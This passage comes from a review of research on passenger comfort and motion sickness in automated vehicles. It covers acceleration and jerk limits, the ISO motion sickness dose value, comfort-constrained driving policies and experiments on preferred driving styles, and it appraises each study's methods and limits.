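| Self-driving shuttle bus | Any horizontal | 0.9 | 0.6 | Bae and colleagues |

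The acceleration limits differ by a factor of about two, and the jerk limits by a factor of more than 40.

The limits differ partly because they are defined differently. Wertheim and Hogema's *Thresholds, comfort and maximum acceptability of horizontal accelerations associated with car driving* distinguishes the acceleration people can just perceive, the boundary of comfort, and the most they will accept. The Swedish limit is the acceleration at which 20% of passengers reported discomfort. The level at which 50% did is 1.18 m/s².

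Posture matters because standing passengers can fall. In the balance tests, people who faced forward without support lost their balance at an average acceleration of 1.6 m/s². The average was 2.6 m/s² when they held a pole and 1.3 m/s² when they faced backward, which is roughly equivalent to facing forward while the vehicle brakes. Passengers belted into a robotaxi don't have this problem, so applying a limit meant for buses would make their trips unnecessarily slow.

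Signal processing can affect a jerk limit as much as the passenger does. Researchers usually calculate jerk from measured acceleration, which amplifies noise, so they filter the data first. Using a different filter lowered the Swedish 20% limit for acceleration from 0.84 to 0.52 m/s² and raised the one for jerk from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³. A planner that calculates unfiltered jerk from its own trajectory cannot safely use either jerk figure.

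Comfort ratings also depend on who gives them. Eight managers at General Motors' test track rated car stops averaging 2.6 m/s² as comfortable, well above the other limits. In a later test of automated transit vehicles, also in Hoberock's review, male transport specialists gave milder ratings than other men in nine of ten comparisons.

Limits can also lose their context when researchers reuse them. *Improving Intelligent Vehicle Control with a Prediction Model of Passenger Comfort* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites 0.84 m/s² and 0.42 m/s³ as the thresholds for discomfort in automated vehicles, but these values match the filtered results from Swedish trains.

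### Different reactions to the same manoeuvre

In Matsui's ranges in the table, the higher number is the limit for the average rating, and the lower number is the limit for a rating one standard deviation worse. For standing passengers, the jerk limit falls from 19.6 to 1.2 m/s³, which shows how much variation an average can conceal.

Xu and colleagues studied such differences on a test track in China. A trained driver took 60 people, aged 21 to 28, through 54 manoeuvres each: turns, lane changes, acceleration from rest, stops, and slowing from 60 to 30 km/h before speeding up again. Phones on the passengers' backs recorded how their bodies moved, and after each manoeuvre the passengers pressed a button for "discomfort" or "no discomfort".

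The researchers then compared passengers of the same sex and similar susceptibility to motion sickness who experienced the same manoeuvre but rated it differently. When the car slowed and sped up again, the peak speed at which passengers' bodies tipped forwards or backwards was 120% higher for the uncomfortable passengers than for the comfortable ones, but their peak deceleration was only 8% higher. A planner that measures only the car's acceleration would give both groups the same comfort score.

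Xu and colleagues conclude that unstable posture causes discomfort. The two are clearly associated in their data, but tension or a poor seating position could cause both. Their better model predicted the button presses with 89% accuracy from body movement, the type of manoeuvre and personal characteristics. They appear to have divided the data by manoeuvre rather than by person, so the same passengers could be in both the training and test data. Accuracy for a new passenger might therefore be lower. A planner using this model would also have to predict the passenger's movement before choosing a trajectory.

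Surprise is another factor. De Winkel and colleagues' participants could not see what was coming, and some said that this was uncomfortable in itself, while Xu and colleagues' driver announced each manoeuvre. Passengers in ordinary traffic are somewhere in between. Neither experiment had traffic, and a stop for a child in the road may feel quite different from an identical stop on an empty track.

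In both experiments, people were also paying attention to the motion to rate it, unlike a passenger who is reading or asleep. Ratings of single pulses also don't show how discomfort builds up over a trip with 30 stops. Hoberock found no studies of repeated starts and stops, and added that people's questionnaire answers may not match what they accept in daily travel.

### Three ways to use the results

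An engineer can put these results into a planner as a penalty, a pass-or-fail bound or a restriction on the available actions.

A penalty discourages uncomfortable motion without forbidding it. In *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning*, Gulati, Jhurani and Kuipers (2013) minimise a weighted sum of travel time, jerk along the path and jerk across it, with weights that can vary between users. Separate weights for each direction fit the experimental evidence well. De Winkel and colleagues' slopes suggest that sideways acceleration should be penalised about 30% more than forward acceleration. Their results give less support for making jerk the main measure of discomfort.

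A pass-or-fail bound is simpler, but it has the same weakness as the benchmarks' comfort checks. With a bound at 1.23 m/s², forward pushes of 0.5 and 1.2 m/s² both pass, although participants would probably call the first "very good" and the second "so-so". The bound may also be far from what passengers want. For example, nuPlan allows more acceleration sideways than in any other direction, but de Winkel and colleagues' participants tolerated sideways motion least.

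The third approach is to prevent the planner from choosing uncomfortable actions. Learned driving systems already have some limits of this kind. According to Kumar and colleagues, most studies of learned car-following allow accelerations from −3 to 3 m/s² or −4 to 4 m/s². These ranges are too wide to guarantee a comfortable ride, and they do not limit jerk.

### Restricting what a policy can do

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) developed a stricter version for driving policies, which are learned rules for choosing the next action. They trained the policies in a simulator with traffic scenes from a Waymo dataset. Every tenth of a second, a policy chooses one of 91 combinations of acceleration and steering rate. The reward has simple terms, such as reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road.

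Without comfort limits, the policies learned to avoid collisions by swerving and braking abruptly at the last second. The highest jerk was about 46 times the limit for aggressive driving. This is a clear case of an optimiser sacrificing an attribute that its objective omits, but the simulator made this unusually easy because a simulated car could go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second.

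The comfort limits come from the Occupant's Preference Metric, which Bae and colleagues proposed in *Personalized comfortable driving experience for autonomous vehicles* (2020). It has five numbers: the maximum acceleration when speeding up, when braking and sideways, and the maximum jerk along and across the road. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe three profiles:

- **Public transport** is the strictest and is meant to keep standing passengers steady. They trace it to the 2008 study of transit vehicles, in which Martin and Litwhiler used no human subjects.
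- **Normal** uses thresholds for seated passengers.
- **Aggressive** uses the extremes of observed human driving, so it reflects what drivers do rather than what passengers like.

They trained policies with the normal and aggressive profiles. At each step, the method works out which actions would keep the car within the limits:

1. It calculates the range of accelerations that the car can reach without too much jerk. With a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, for example, a car braking at 1 m/s² can brake at anything from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s² in the next step. The same calculation applies sideways.
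2. It tests 17 steering rates around the previous one. For each, it calculates which accelerations would keep both the forward and the sideways motion within their ranges.
3. It fits a large rectangle inside the set of allowed combinations and spreads the 91 choices across it. The middle choice repeats the previous action where possible.

Steering and acceleration have to go together because sideways acceleration depends on both the steering angle *δ* and the speed *v*. For a car with wheelbase *L* (the distance between its axles), it is approximately

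$$a_{\text{sideways}} = \frac{v^2 \tan\delta}{L}.$$

If the lateral acceleration limit is 2 m/s² and the wheelbase is 2.8 metres, the front wheels can turn by about 13 degrees at 18 km/h but only half a degree at 90 km/h. Clipping is a simpler method that keeps the original 91 choices and moves any that break a limit to the nearest allowed value. At high speed, this turns many of the choices into the same action, so fine steering is difficult. Spreading the choices across the allowed range at each step avoids this problem.

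The new method kept violations below 0.01%, but performance fell:

| Comfort limits | Reached goal | Collided | Left the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive, clipped | 96.77% | 1.68% | 0.80% |
| Aggressive, new method | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Normal, clipped | 92.51% | 2.12% | 1.22% |
| Normal, new method | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues say that enforcing the limits "costs little", which is reasonable for goals reached but not for collisions, which more than tripled even under the aggressive profile. Some of that increase does not reflect a real trade-off between comfort and safety, because the unrestricted policies used manoeuvres that no real car could perform to avoid collisions. Comparing the two profiles is fairer, and collisions were more than a third higher under the normal profile (2.27%) than under the aggressive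 one (1.65%). The new method's advantage over clipping is small, and it had slightly more collisions than clipping under the normal profile.

The limits also did not make the policies drive gently. Under the aggressive profile, forward acceleration or braking exceeded the normal limits in about 74% of steps. The reward included no incentive to drive more smoothly than the limits required. Rothenhäusler and colleagues suggest using the reward to improve driving style within the limits, which would probably help passengers more than a limit alone.

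### When an emergency needs harder braking

A restricted policy cannot brake harder than its profile allows, even to avoid a collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h when an obstacle appears 20 metres ahead. Braking immediately at 8 m/s² would stop it in 14 metres. With braking capped at 4 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 29 km/h. If jerk were also capped at 4 m/s³, the brakes would take one second to reach 4 m/s², and the car would hit the obstacle at 40 km/h.

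Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits reduce a policy's ability to react defensively. They respond that an operator can choose a looser profile, and that the aggressive profile already covers the range that human drivers use. But a profile loose enough for emergencies also permits rough driving the rest of the time. They criticise penalties because a policy will accept discomfort whenever the benefit is large enough, but a passenger would want it to do so in an emergency.

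A separate safety system can resolve this conflict by overriding the comfort limits only when necessary, as the emergency stop in *Mosaic* does. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines adjustable penalties for discomfort with a fixed weight on collision risk and a supervisor that can change the car's commands. In simulations, the supervisor intervened in 1.6% of the frames used for learning, and the full system had no collisions. The passengers were also simulated, so the tests do not show how the interventions would feel. Hard braking for a hazard that isn't there would jolt passengers without any benefit.

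## Motion sickness experiments and planners that use them

Limits on acceleration and jerk apply to one movement at a time, but motion sickness builds up over many minutes, so a car can stay within the limits and still make a passenger nauseous by the end of the trip.

Motion sickness is common. *Investigating the impact of different road scenarios on the induction intensity* cites a survey of 4,479 people in five countries, 46% of whom had experienced it in the past five years. Forecasts for automated cars depend on what they count. *Vestibular time constant and individual susceptibility to motion sickness in real-world driving* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 6–10% of American adults would often, usually or always feel some sickness in a fully automated car. *Frequency Shaping-Based Control Framework for Reducing Motion Sickness in Autonomous Vehicles* cites a forecast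 that about two-thirds of passengers would experience motion sickness.

### Why passengers get sick more easily than drivers

Motion sickness is usually explained by sensory conflict. The brain uses an internal model of the body and its surroundings to predict sensory signals. Irmak, de Winkel and colleagues (2021), in *Individual motion perception parameters and motion sickness frequency sensitivity in fore-aft motion*, describe the hypothesis that mismatches between predicted and actual signals accumulate and eventually cause symptoms.

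Drivers expect the car to slow down when they brake, and passengers who watch the road can see a bend coming. Passengers who are reading have neither advantage, and they also get conflicting signals because the page looks stationary while the inner ear senses the car braking and turning.

The theory may also explain why slow motion is the most sickening. *Optimal speed profile on a given road for motion sickness reduction* (Certosini, Capitani and Annicchiarico, 2020) cites evidence that vision dominates the perception of motion below about 0.1 Hz and the inner ear dominates above it. Sickness is worst in the range where neither clearly dominates. The inner ear also cannot distinguish a sideways or forward push from a tilt of the head, so the brain treats slow changes as tilt and fast ones as acceleration. Irmak and colleagues estimated that the crossover between the two averaged 0.21 Hz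 among 14 people, with a range of 0.04 to 0.42 Hz.

A rival theory is that loss of postural stability causes motion sickness. Irmak and colleagues favour the sensory conflict theory because of strong neural evidence for internal models, but they did not test the two theories against each other.

If unexpected motion makes passengers sick, a warning should help even when the motion stays the same. Aledhari and colleagues describe an experiment in which Li and Chen gave 20 people a seat cushion that vibrated to announce the car's next movement. With the cues, participants anticipated the movement correctly 89% of the time on average, and sickness decreased. A planner computes the car's movements a few seconds ahead, so it could trigger such cues without making the trip longer.

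### The motion sickness dose value

The separate sickness measure in the ISO 2631-1 standard is the motion sickness dose value (MSDV):

$$MSDV = \left[\int_0^T a_w(t)^2\,dt\right]^{1/2}.$$

Here $a_w$ is acceleration after a frequency weighting called $W_f$, and *T* is the length of the exposure. The weighting is close to 1 between about 0.15 and 0.2 Hz, falls to about 0.7 at 0.1 Hz and 0.6 at 0.3 Hz, and is 0.22 at 0.5 Hz.

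The dose equals the r.m.s. weighted acceleration times the square root of the duration. For 0.2 m/s² over 20 minutes, it is

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{1200} \approx 6.9 \text{ m/s}^{1.5}.$$

An annex to the standard estimates the percentage of unadapted adults who may vomit as one-third of the dose, which is 2.3% in this example. Doubling the acceleration would double this estimate, while doubling the duration would raise it by 41%.

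The factor of one-third comes from studies of vertical motion, largely on ships, but cars make people sick mostly through horizontal motion. In *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort*, three drivers drove two cars around a 26-kilometre route near Bilbao, Spain, and horizontal accelerations contributed far more to passengers' discomfort than vertical ones. Engineers therefore apply the dose to horizontal motion, although ISO gives guidance on interpreting it only for vertical motion.

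The planners also combine forward and sideways motion in different ways. *Mitigating Motion Sickness with Optimization-based Motion Planning* (Zheng, Shyrokau and Keviczky, 2023) adds the squares of the two accelerations before taking the root, while *Optimal Trajectory Planning for Mitigated Motion Sickness* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) calculates a dose for each direction and adds the two. Doses of 3 and 4 would combine to 5 by the first method and 7 by the second, so the papers' results can be compared as percentages but not as absolute values.

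The dose has other limitations. Diels, Ye and colleagues point out in *Motion Sickness in Automated Vehicles* that existing predictions estimate how many people will vomit, while milder sickness matters more in cars and may depend differently on frequency and acceleration. They add that the predictions ignore vision, anticipation, which way the seat faces and how far it reclines. Two passengers in the same car get the same dose even if one is reading and the other is watching the road. The dose also never decreases, although people recover on a long straight stretch.

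### Measuring milder sickness

Researchers who study milder sickness often use the Misery Scale (MISC), on which people rate how they feel at the moment from 0 to 10:

- 0 means no problems, and 1 means uneasiness without specific symptoms.
- 2 to 5 cover symptoms such as dizziness, headache, warmth and sweating, with increasing severity but no nausea.
- 6 to 8 cover slight to severe nausea.
- 9 means near retching, and 10 means vomiting.

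People can give a MISC rating every 30 seconds while doing something else, and experimenters often stop the ride when the rating reaches 6. The steps on the scale are not evenly spaced, however. According to Aledhari and colleagues, *How feelings of unpleasantness develop during the progression of motion sickness symptoms* (Reuten, Nooij and colleagues, 2021) found that people generally feel worse as their symptoms progress but get some relief at the onset of nausea. An average MISC rating is therefore only a rough measure of how unpleasant a ride was.

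### Which frequencies make people sick

The evidence for a peak near 0.2 Hz is weaker for horizontal motion than the standard's weighting suggests. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment that found such a peak, but also a 2004 experiment in which sideways motion was about equally sickening from 0.03 to 0.2 Hz.

Irmak and colleagues moved 23 blindfolded people forwards and backwards in a simulator for up to 30 minutes at a time. The peak acceleration was always 2 m/s², and each session used one of five frequencies from 0.15 to 0.5 Hz. For the group as a whole, sickness did not clearly depend on frequency, although the standard's weighting falls by more than three-quarters over this range.

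This may be because individuals differ. Some participants were sickest at middle frequencies, others at the lowest or highest. But each person provided at most five data points, only 12 completed every session before the pandemic stopped the study, and only seven ever reached mild nausea, all of which makes differences harder to detect. One statistical criterion favoured a separate curve for each person, while a stricter one favoured a single flat line for everybody. A planner that targets one narrow frequency band would probably suit some passengers much better than others, but the experiment is too small to establish this.

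Real driving contains a lot of motion at even lower frequencies. *Visually induced motion sickness correlates with on-road car sickness* reports measurements from hour-long drives in which passengers did a visual task. Forward acceleration and braking were strongest between 0.01 and 0.04 Hz, or one cycle every 25 to 100 seconds, and sideways acceleration between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz. At 0.04 Hz the standard's weighting removes about 90% of the acceleration, some of which contributes to motion sickness if the 2004 experiment is right.

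The same study included a ten-minute test of sickness caused by vision. The median of participants' average MISC ratings was 2.5 in that test and 2.1 in the hour-long drive. Visual input can evidently have a large effect that a dose calculated from the car's motion would not reflect.

### Sickness on the road

Kim and colleagues studied 24 women with at least average susceptibility to motion sickness. The women watched videos in the back of an electric car on suburban roads in South Korea, with curtains blocking their view. Professional drivers followed 13 acceleration and braking profiles, each on a separate day for half an hour. Three women missed the four acceleration rides.

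| | Acceleration rides | Braking rides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target acceleration or braking | 2.0–2.9 m/s² | 1.0–2.0 m/s² |
| Jerk | 4.9–14.7 m/s³ | 0.7–6.5 m/s³ |
| Mean MISC after 30 minutes | 3.4 | 3.7 |

The braking rides were gentler by both of the usual proxies for comfort but no less sickening. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the small difference in ratings was significant, and the rides differed in more than jerk. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a lower limit on jerk will prevent sickness. In both kinds of ride, ratings rose mostly during the first 18 minutes, which is far longer than the tests normally used to benchmark planners.

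Since everyone watched videos, the experiment does not show how much worse this was than looking out of the window. It does provide good evidence that the same people tended to get sick from one ride to the next, but a standard questionnaire about past motion sickness did not significantly predict who they would be. Jain and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the questionnaire and sickness in their simulator.

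A clinical rotating-chair test measures how long the eyes' response continues after a rotation. It distinguished women who became nauseous during the braking rides significantly better than the questionnaire did, but it was not significantly better for the acceleration rides. Robotaxi companies are unlikely to give customers this test, but the consistency between rides suggests that a passenger's earlier trips could help predict motion sickness on later ones.

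### Choosing speeds to limit sickness

The simplest way for a planner to use a sickness model is to keep the path fixed and optimise the speed. Certosini and colleagues simulated this on 120 kilometres of Italian motorway, most of it a winding mountain crossing. They compared objectives that combined travel time with different penalties, and used a sickness model to estimate the percentage of people who would vomit.

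| Penalty added to travel time | Travel time | Highest predicted vomiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost none | 58 min | 31.7% |
| Jerk (three weights) | 67–68 min | 38.6–43.7% |
| Acceleration | 71 min | 21.3% |
| Current sickness disturbance | 72 min | 21.0% |
| Adaptive sickness, low weight | 69 min | 20.6% |
| Adaptive sickness, medium weight | 72 min | 18.3% |
| Adaptive sickness, high weight | 76 min | 14.8% |

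The adaptive version multiplies the model's estimate of how disturbing the motion is now by its estimate of how much sickness has already built up. It therefore lets the car drive fast early in a trip and slows it down in bends once passengers are at risk. The model also allows for recovery. Certosini and colleagues note that with the standard's dose, which never falls, the car would slow down needlessly on straight roads that follow winding ones.

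These results are all simulated. The prediction that nearly a third of passengers would vomit during an hour on a motorway seems much too high, so the differences between rows are more useful than the percentages. Certosini and colleagues checked the ranking with the ISO method and got consistent results, although both methods assume that sickness comes from acceleration at certain frequencies.

The results suggest that an objective can leave out sickness without doing great harm. An ordinary acceleration penalty achieved most of the predicted reduction in sickness, with about the same travel time as the medium adaptive setting. In earlier work by Certosini and colleagues, however, simply tightening the limit on acceleration was ineffective.

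### How lower jerk can cause more sickness

Surprisingly, the table shows that the jerk penalty increased predicted sickness as well as making the trip about nine minutes longer. Certosini and colleagues do not identify the cause. One likely cause is that the penalty applied only to jerk along the road, so it did not directly discourage sideways acceleration in bends. Another is that lower jerk stretches manoeuvres into the frequencies that make people sick.

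Suppose a car slows by 2 m/s (about 7 km/h) and speeds up again, with its acceleration following one cycle of a sine wave. If the manoeuvre lasts *T* seconds, the peak acceleration is $2\pi/T$ and the peak jerk is $4\pi^2/T^2$. If we treat the manoeuvre as one cycle of a steady oscillation, the motion sickness dose is the peak acceleration times $\sqrt{T/2}$ times the ISO weighting at the frequency $1/T$.

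| Duration | Frequency | Peak acceleration | Peak jerk | Sickness dose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 0.5 Hz | 3.1 m/s² | 9.9 m/s³ | 0.7 m/s$^{1.5}$ |
| 5 s | 0.2 Hz | 1.3 m/s² | 1.6 m/s³ | 2.0 m/s$^{1.5}$ |
| 10 s | 0.1 Hz | 0.6 m/s² | 0.4 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s$^{1.5}$ |
| 20 s | 0.05 Hz | 0.3 m/s² | 0.1 m/s³ | 0.2 m/s$^{1.5}$ |

Stretching the manoeuvre from two to five seconds cuts peak jerk by 84% but nearly triples the motion sickness dose. A planner that penalises jerk would score the five-second version much better. A passenger watching the road might also prefer it, since the two-second version is a violent lurch, but repeating the five-second version for half an hour could make a passenger sick if they are reading.

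Stretching the maneuver further reduces both jerk and the motion sickness dose, but the car drives slowly for longer. How much this helps is uncertain. If horizontal motion is equally sickening down to 0.03 Hz, the dose for the 20-second version would be about 1.0 instead of 0.2.

The conflict between reducing jerk and reducing motion sickness also depends on the manoeuvre. Taking 5 seconds instead of 2.5 for a 3.5-metre lane change cuts peak jerk by seven-eighths and the motion sickness dose by about 9%. Reducing jerk doesn't worsen sickness in this case, but it reduces sickness much less than discomfort.

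### Moving acceleration out of the sensitive band

Frequency shaping puts the weighting inside the planner's objective. Zheng and colleagues minimise

$$J = \int \left(a_{x,f}^2 + a_{y,f}^2\right)dt + W\,T,$$

where $a_{x,f}$ and $a_{y,f}$ are the forward and sideways accelerations after a filter that keeps mainly the sickening frequencies, *T* is travel time and *W* is its weight. The planner can then choose motion outside the sensitive band even if the acceleration is stronger.

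The frequency-shaping planner was tested in simulation on a 920-metre route off a Dutch motorway, with two roundabouts and 11 turns. Compared with a planner that penalised all acceleration equally and completed the route in the same time, it lowered the squared motion sickness dose by 7.5–11.3%, which is a reduction of only 4–6% in the dose itself, but raised general discomfort from acceleration by 8.3–11.7%. The car braked later and harder before the first bend, took the sharpest bends more gently and sped up more briskly afterwards.

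That looks like a poor trade-off for a passenger looking out of the window, but it may be worthwhile for one who is reading. The extra computation is also considerable, since the plain acceleration planner took only about a quarter to a third as long. Zheng and colleagues say it is an open question whether the benefit is worth it.

A planner can produce unwanted motion even when it optimises a proxy based on human experiments. The filter in Zheng and colleagues' planner responds to acceleration with a delay, so hard braking at the end of a plan would barely register before the plan was over. They fixed this by running the filter for another 30 seconds with no acceleration and adding the result to the objective. A related problem remained when the planner looked only a few seconds ahead and replanned at every step. With very short steps, it could command a burst of acceleration at the start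 of each plan before the filter reacted. The car carried out only that first step of each plan, so the ride had abrupt jumps in acceleration. Longer steps of half a second gave better results.

Human drivers do not seem to minimise motion sickness dose well. Zheng and colleagues had six young men drive the real route, and the simulated planner's squared dose was 32% lower than the best driver's. The plain planner's general acceleration discomfort was 19% lower than the best driver's. However, the planners drove on an empty simulated road while the men drove a real car, and no passengers rated either ride.

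*Comfort-Oriented Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rajesh, Zheng and Shyrokau, 2023) describes a learned planner whose training objective also includes a frequency-weighted discomfort term.

### A trial with people

Jain and colleagues tested a sickness-aware planner on 16 people, nearly all of them young men. The planner chose the speed and a path within the road to minimise a weighted sum of MSDV and travel time. It planned 100 metres ahead and carried the accumulated dose from one plan to the next.

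Participants sat in a moving simulator and answered quiz questions on a tablet, and were told not to look out. Each took the same winding 16.7-kilometre trip twice, at least a week apart, once with the new planner and once with a fairly aggressive computer driver. Half had the new planner first.

| | Aggressive driver | Sickness-aware planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trip time | 30 min | 45 min |
| Speed range | 18–79 km/h | 11–36 km/h |
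| MSDV of the simulated car | 72.7 m/s$^{1.5}$ | 34 m/s$^{1.5}$ |
| People who reached nausea and stopped | 7 | 1 |

By the end, the mean MISC rating was 65% lower with the new planner, and all 16 participants were less sick with it. The true difference may be larger, because the calculation kept people's ratings at 6 after they stopped, although they would probably have got worse if they had continued.

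This is good evidence that changing how a car drives can prevent sickness in people, not just in models, but much weaker evidence for the sickness term itself. The new planner was 50% slower than an aggressive driver, on a road the researchers designed to cause sickness. A planner that penalised ordinary acceleration and took 45 minutes might have done nearly as well, as it did in Certosini and colleagues' simulations. The simulator also reproduced little of the motion below 0.2 Hz, where much of the sickening motion in real driving may lie.

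The extra time would be smaller on many ordinary roads. Jain and colleagues expect it to be limited on motorways with few sickening bends, where speed limits already constrain the car. Allowing the car to move one metre from the lane centre instead of half a metre reduced the dose by 19% and travel time by 4%, because the car could cut corners. More room gave diminishing returns, and an ordinary lane leaves a car less than a metre on each side. *Fundamentals of motion planning for mitigating motion sickness in automated vehicles*, a simulation study by Htike, Papaioannou and colleagues, found that road width made a negligible difference on longer roads, so corner cutting probably helps mainly where bends are frequent.

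Jain and colleagues conclude that no single weight on sickness would suit everyone and, like Certosini and colleagues, suggest letting passengers adjust the balance between sickness and travel time. But symptoms lag behind the driving that causes them. A passenger who feels fine after five minutes may ask the car to hurry and regret it a quarter of an hour later, so the setting would work best for people who already know how easily they get sick. Alternatively, Jain and colleagues suggest that before a winding stretch, the car could ask passengers to put their work down and watch the road.

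## Experiments on preferred driving style

Passengers differ in how easily they get sick and in how much they mind a slow trip. In most experiments, people have preferred to be driven more calmly than they drive themselves. A car that copied each passenger's own driving would spare them from having to describe what they want, but it may drive less calmly than they would like.

### The case for copying the passenger

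*Should my automated car drive as I do?* (Delmas, Camps and Lemercier, 2023) sets out the psychological argument for automated cars that imitate their users' driving. In the "multiple comfort zones" model of driving, drivers try to keep four things within a range that suits them: their distance from hazards, the smoothness of the ride, their compliance with legal and social rules, and their progress towards the destination. These ranges differ from person to person. A car that copied someone's driving would stay within that person's ranges, while a car with an unfamiliar style might, for example, pass a parked lorry too closely for their comfort.

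There is also a practical argument for matching the driver's preferred speed in cars that let the driver read or work but may ask them to take over. If the car has been travelling at the speed they would have chosen, they are more likely to be able to manage the situation when they take over.

Familiar driving should also be easier to predict and trust. Pan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance*, describe an earlier study in which people trusted a car more and took control from it less often when it drove the way they preferred. But this supports imitating a passenger's own driving only if people prefer the way they drive themselves. A 2016 motorway study by Griesche and colleagues, which Delmas and colleagues cite, offers more direct support. Its participants preferred a personalised style to artificial alternatives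 when overtaking, especially when another car was approaching in the left lane at 160 km/h.

### Human drivers and a machine-learned controller

Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, compared human driving with a learned controller. They put 24 drivers, aged 20 to 49, in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds for a five-mile route through countryside and villages. The simulated car drove itself in one of three styles:

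- Defensive was a recording of a cautious driver who scored low on a questionnaire about sensation seeking, the appetite for risk and excitement.
- Aggressive was a recording of a faster driver who scored high on it.
- Turner was a neural network, trained on ten people's driving, that chose the speed and the rate of turning.

Participants experienced each style twice, on separate days, rating its comfort one time and its naturalness the other. A beep prompted them for a rating from −5 to +5 at 24 points along the route. The briefing defined a comfortable style as one that causes no uneasiness or discomfort, and a natural style as the one "closest to your own driving".

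The results are odds ratios. A ratio of 7.21, for example, means that a passenger with an even chance of giving Turner a high comfort rating would have about an 88% chance of giving Defensive one.

| Comparison | Comfort | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive over Turner | 7.21 | 4.98 |
| Defensive over Aggressive | 4.01 | 1.92 |
| Aggressive over Turner | 1.80 | 2.59 |

Both human drivers did better than the network on comfort and naturalness. The larger gap in comfort is between the two humans, while the larger gap in naturalness is between the aggressive human and the network. Comfort therefore seems to depend more on which human the car drives like than on whether it drives like a human, and the reverse seems true of naturalness. Participants' overall ratings after each drive fit this pattern, since they found the aggressive human significantly more natural than the network but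 not significantly more comfortable.

The experiment is weaker evidence against machine driving in general. Turner was itself trained to imitate people, but on little data, and simple, hand-tuned controllers carried out its plans. Participants may have disliked it because its speed fluctuated more than Defensive's. A better network might have done as well as the recordings.

Other studies have found no advantage for human-like driving, or even a disadvantage. Peng and colleagues cite a test of a slow automated pod that either peeked out cautiously at a junction, as a person might, or crossed as if it already knew the road was clear. People trusted it equally in both cases. They also discuss a study in which participants rated a controller that rigidly followed the lane centre higher than more human-like ones.

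### Riding with one's own steering

Nobody in the Leeds experiment rode with a copy of their own driving. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, tested this in a moving simulator in Germany. Participants first steered along a winding five-kilometre rural road, supposedly to get to know it, while the simulator secretly recorded them. The car then took them along the same road in four styles, in dry weather and in rain:

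- Passive had the lowest limits on acceleration, cut bends only slightly and moved about 22 cm away from oncoming traffic.
- Rail had average limits and aimed for the centre of the lane.
- Sportive had the highest limits and cut bends the most.
- Replay repeated the participant's own steering.

The acceleration limits came from an earlier study of people driving on real rural roads. Passive used the 15th percentile, Rail the mean and Sportive the 85th percentile.

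| Style | Comfort (out of 10) | Naturalness (out of 10) | Predictability (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passive | 8.40 | 8.44 | 8.44 | 3.95 |
| Rail | 7.92 | 8.01 | 7.87 | 3.89 |
| Replay | 7.06 | 7.98 | 7.63 | 3.55 |
| Sportive | 5.80 | 6.84 | 6.64 | 3.04 |

Participants found Passive significantly more comfortable, predictable and trustworthy than their own steering (Replay). The predictability result counts against one of the main arguments for imitation. Naturalness ratings again differed from comfort ratings, with Passive scoring only slightly, and not significantly, higher than Replay.

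In the final survey, only 18% of respondents said they had clearly recognised their own steering, while 59% saw some similarity and 23% saw none.

This is limited evidence that people generally reject their own driving style. The replay copied only participants' steering, because the car controlled the speed during the recording too. Half of the participants had never driven in a simulator, and people can drive more aggressively in one because nobody can get hurt. The recordings may therefore be clumsier or rougher than their driving on real roads. Ten of the original 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness, so the results describe only the 32 who coped best with the motion.

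An earlier experiment, *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* by Basu and colleagues (2017), reached a similar conclusion with 15 Americans in a simple simulator without motion. According to the summary in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics on Driving Style* by Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), participants preferred a more defensive style than their own in every situation except lane changes, where they preferred a more aggressive one. They wanted the car to drive the way they thought they drove, which was often not how they actually drove. With so few participants, the lane-change exception could easily be due to chance.

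### A defensive car on the motorway

Vasile and colleagues studied the question on a 71-kilometre motorway route near Stuttgart. Their 42 participants all worked for Mercedes-Benz, though not on driver assistance. Each drove the first half of the route as usual and the second half the way they would want an automated car to drive. They then rode the same route in the passenger seat of a car that the researchers presented as automated. In this Wizard-of-Oz setup, participants could see a "safety driver" at the wheel, who made some of the manoeuvres. Ordinary assistance systems did the rest of the driving, about 76% of the time.

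The researchers scored the driving of the participants and the automated car from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), based on top speed, the typical time gap to the car ahead, the share of time with a gap under one second, and the share of time above the speed limit. Participants averaged 0.38 and the automated car 0.18.

During the ride, participants rated comfort and safety from −3 to +3. The 23 whose driving was similar to the car's rated its comfort 2.26 on average, compared with 1.83 from the 19 whose driving was more aggressive. Similarity had no relationship with how safe they felt. Trust in automated systems rose slightly after the ride, with no significant difference between the groups.

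The comfort result gives only limited support for imitation because the car always drove defensively. Only fairly calm drivers could get a match, and nobody rode in a car that drove more aggressively than they did. The lower ratings might come from a dislike of unfamiliar driving, or from fast drivers' impatience with a car that obeys every speed limit. The statistical test also treated 2,544 individual ratings, about 60 per person, as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

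The difference was small. Even the mismatched group scored well above the middle of the scale, and 26 of the 42 participants said the car's style was one they would want. Designing this car without accounting for personal driving style did little harm to most passengers.

When participants demonstrated how an automated car should drive, they drove almost exactly as they had before, averaging 0.36. But they were still at the wheel and could see and control what came next. People may find it hard to show how they would like to be driven while they are driving.

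### Preferred speeds and settings

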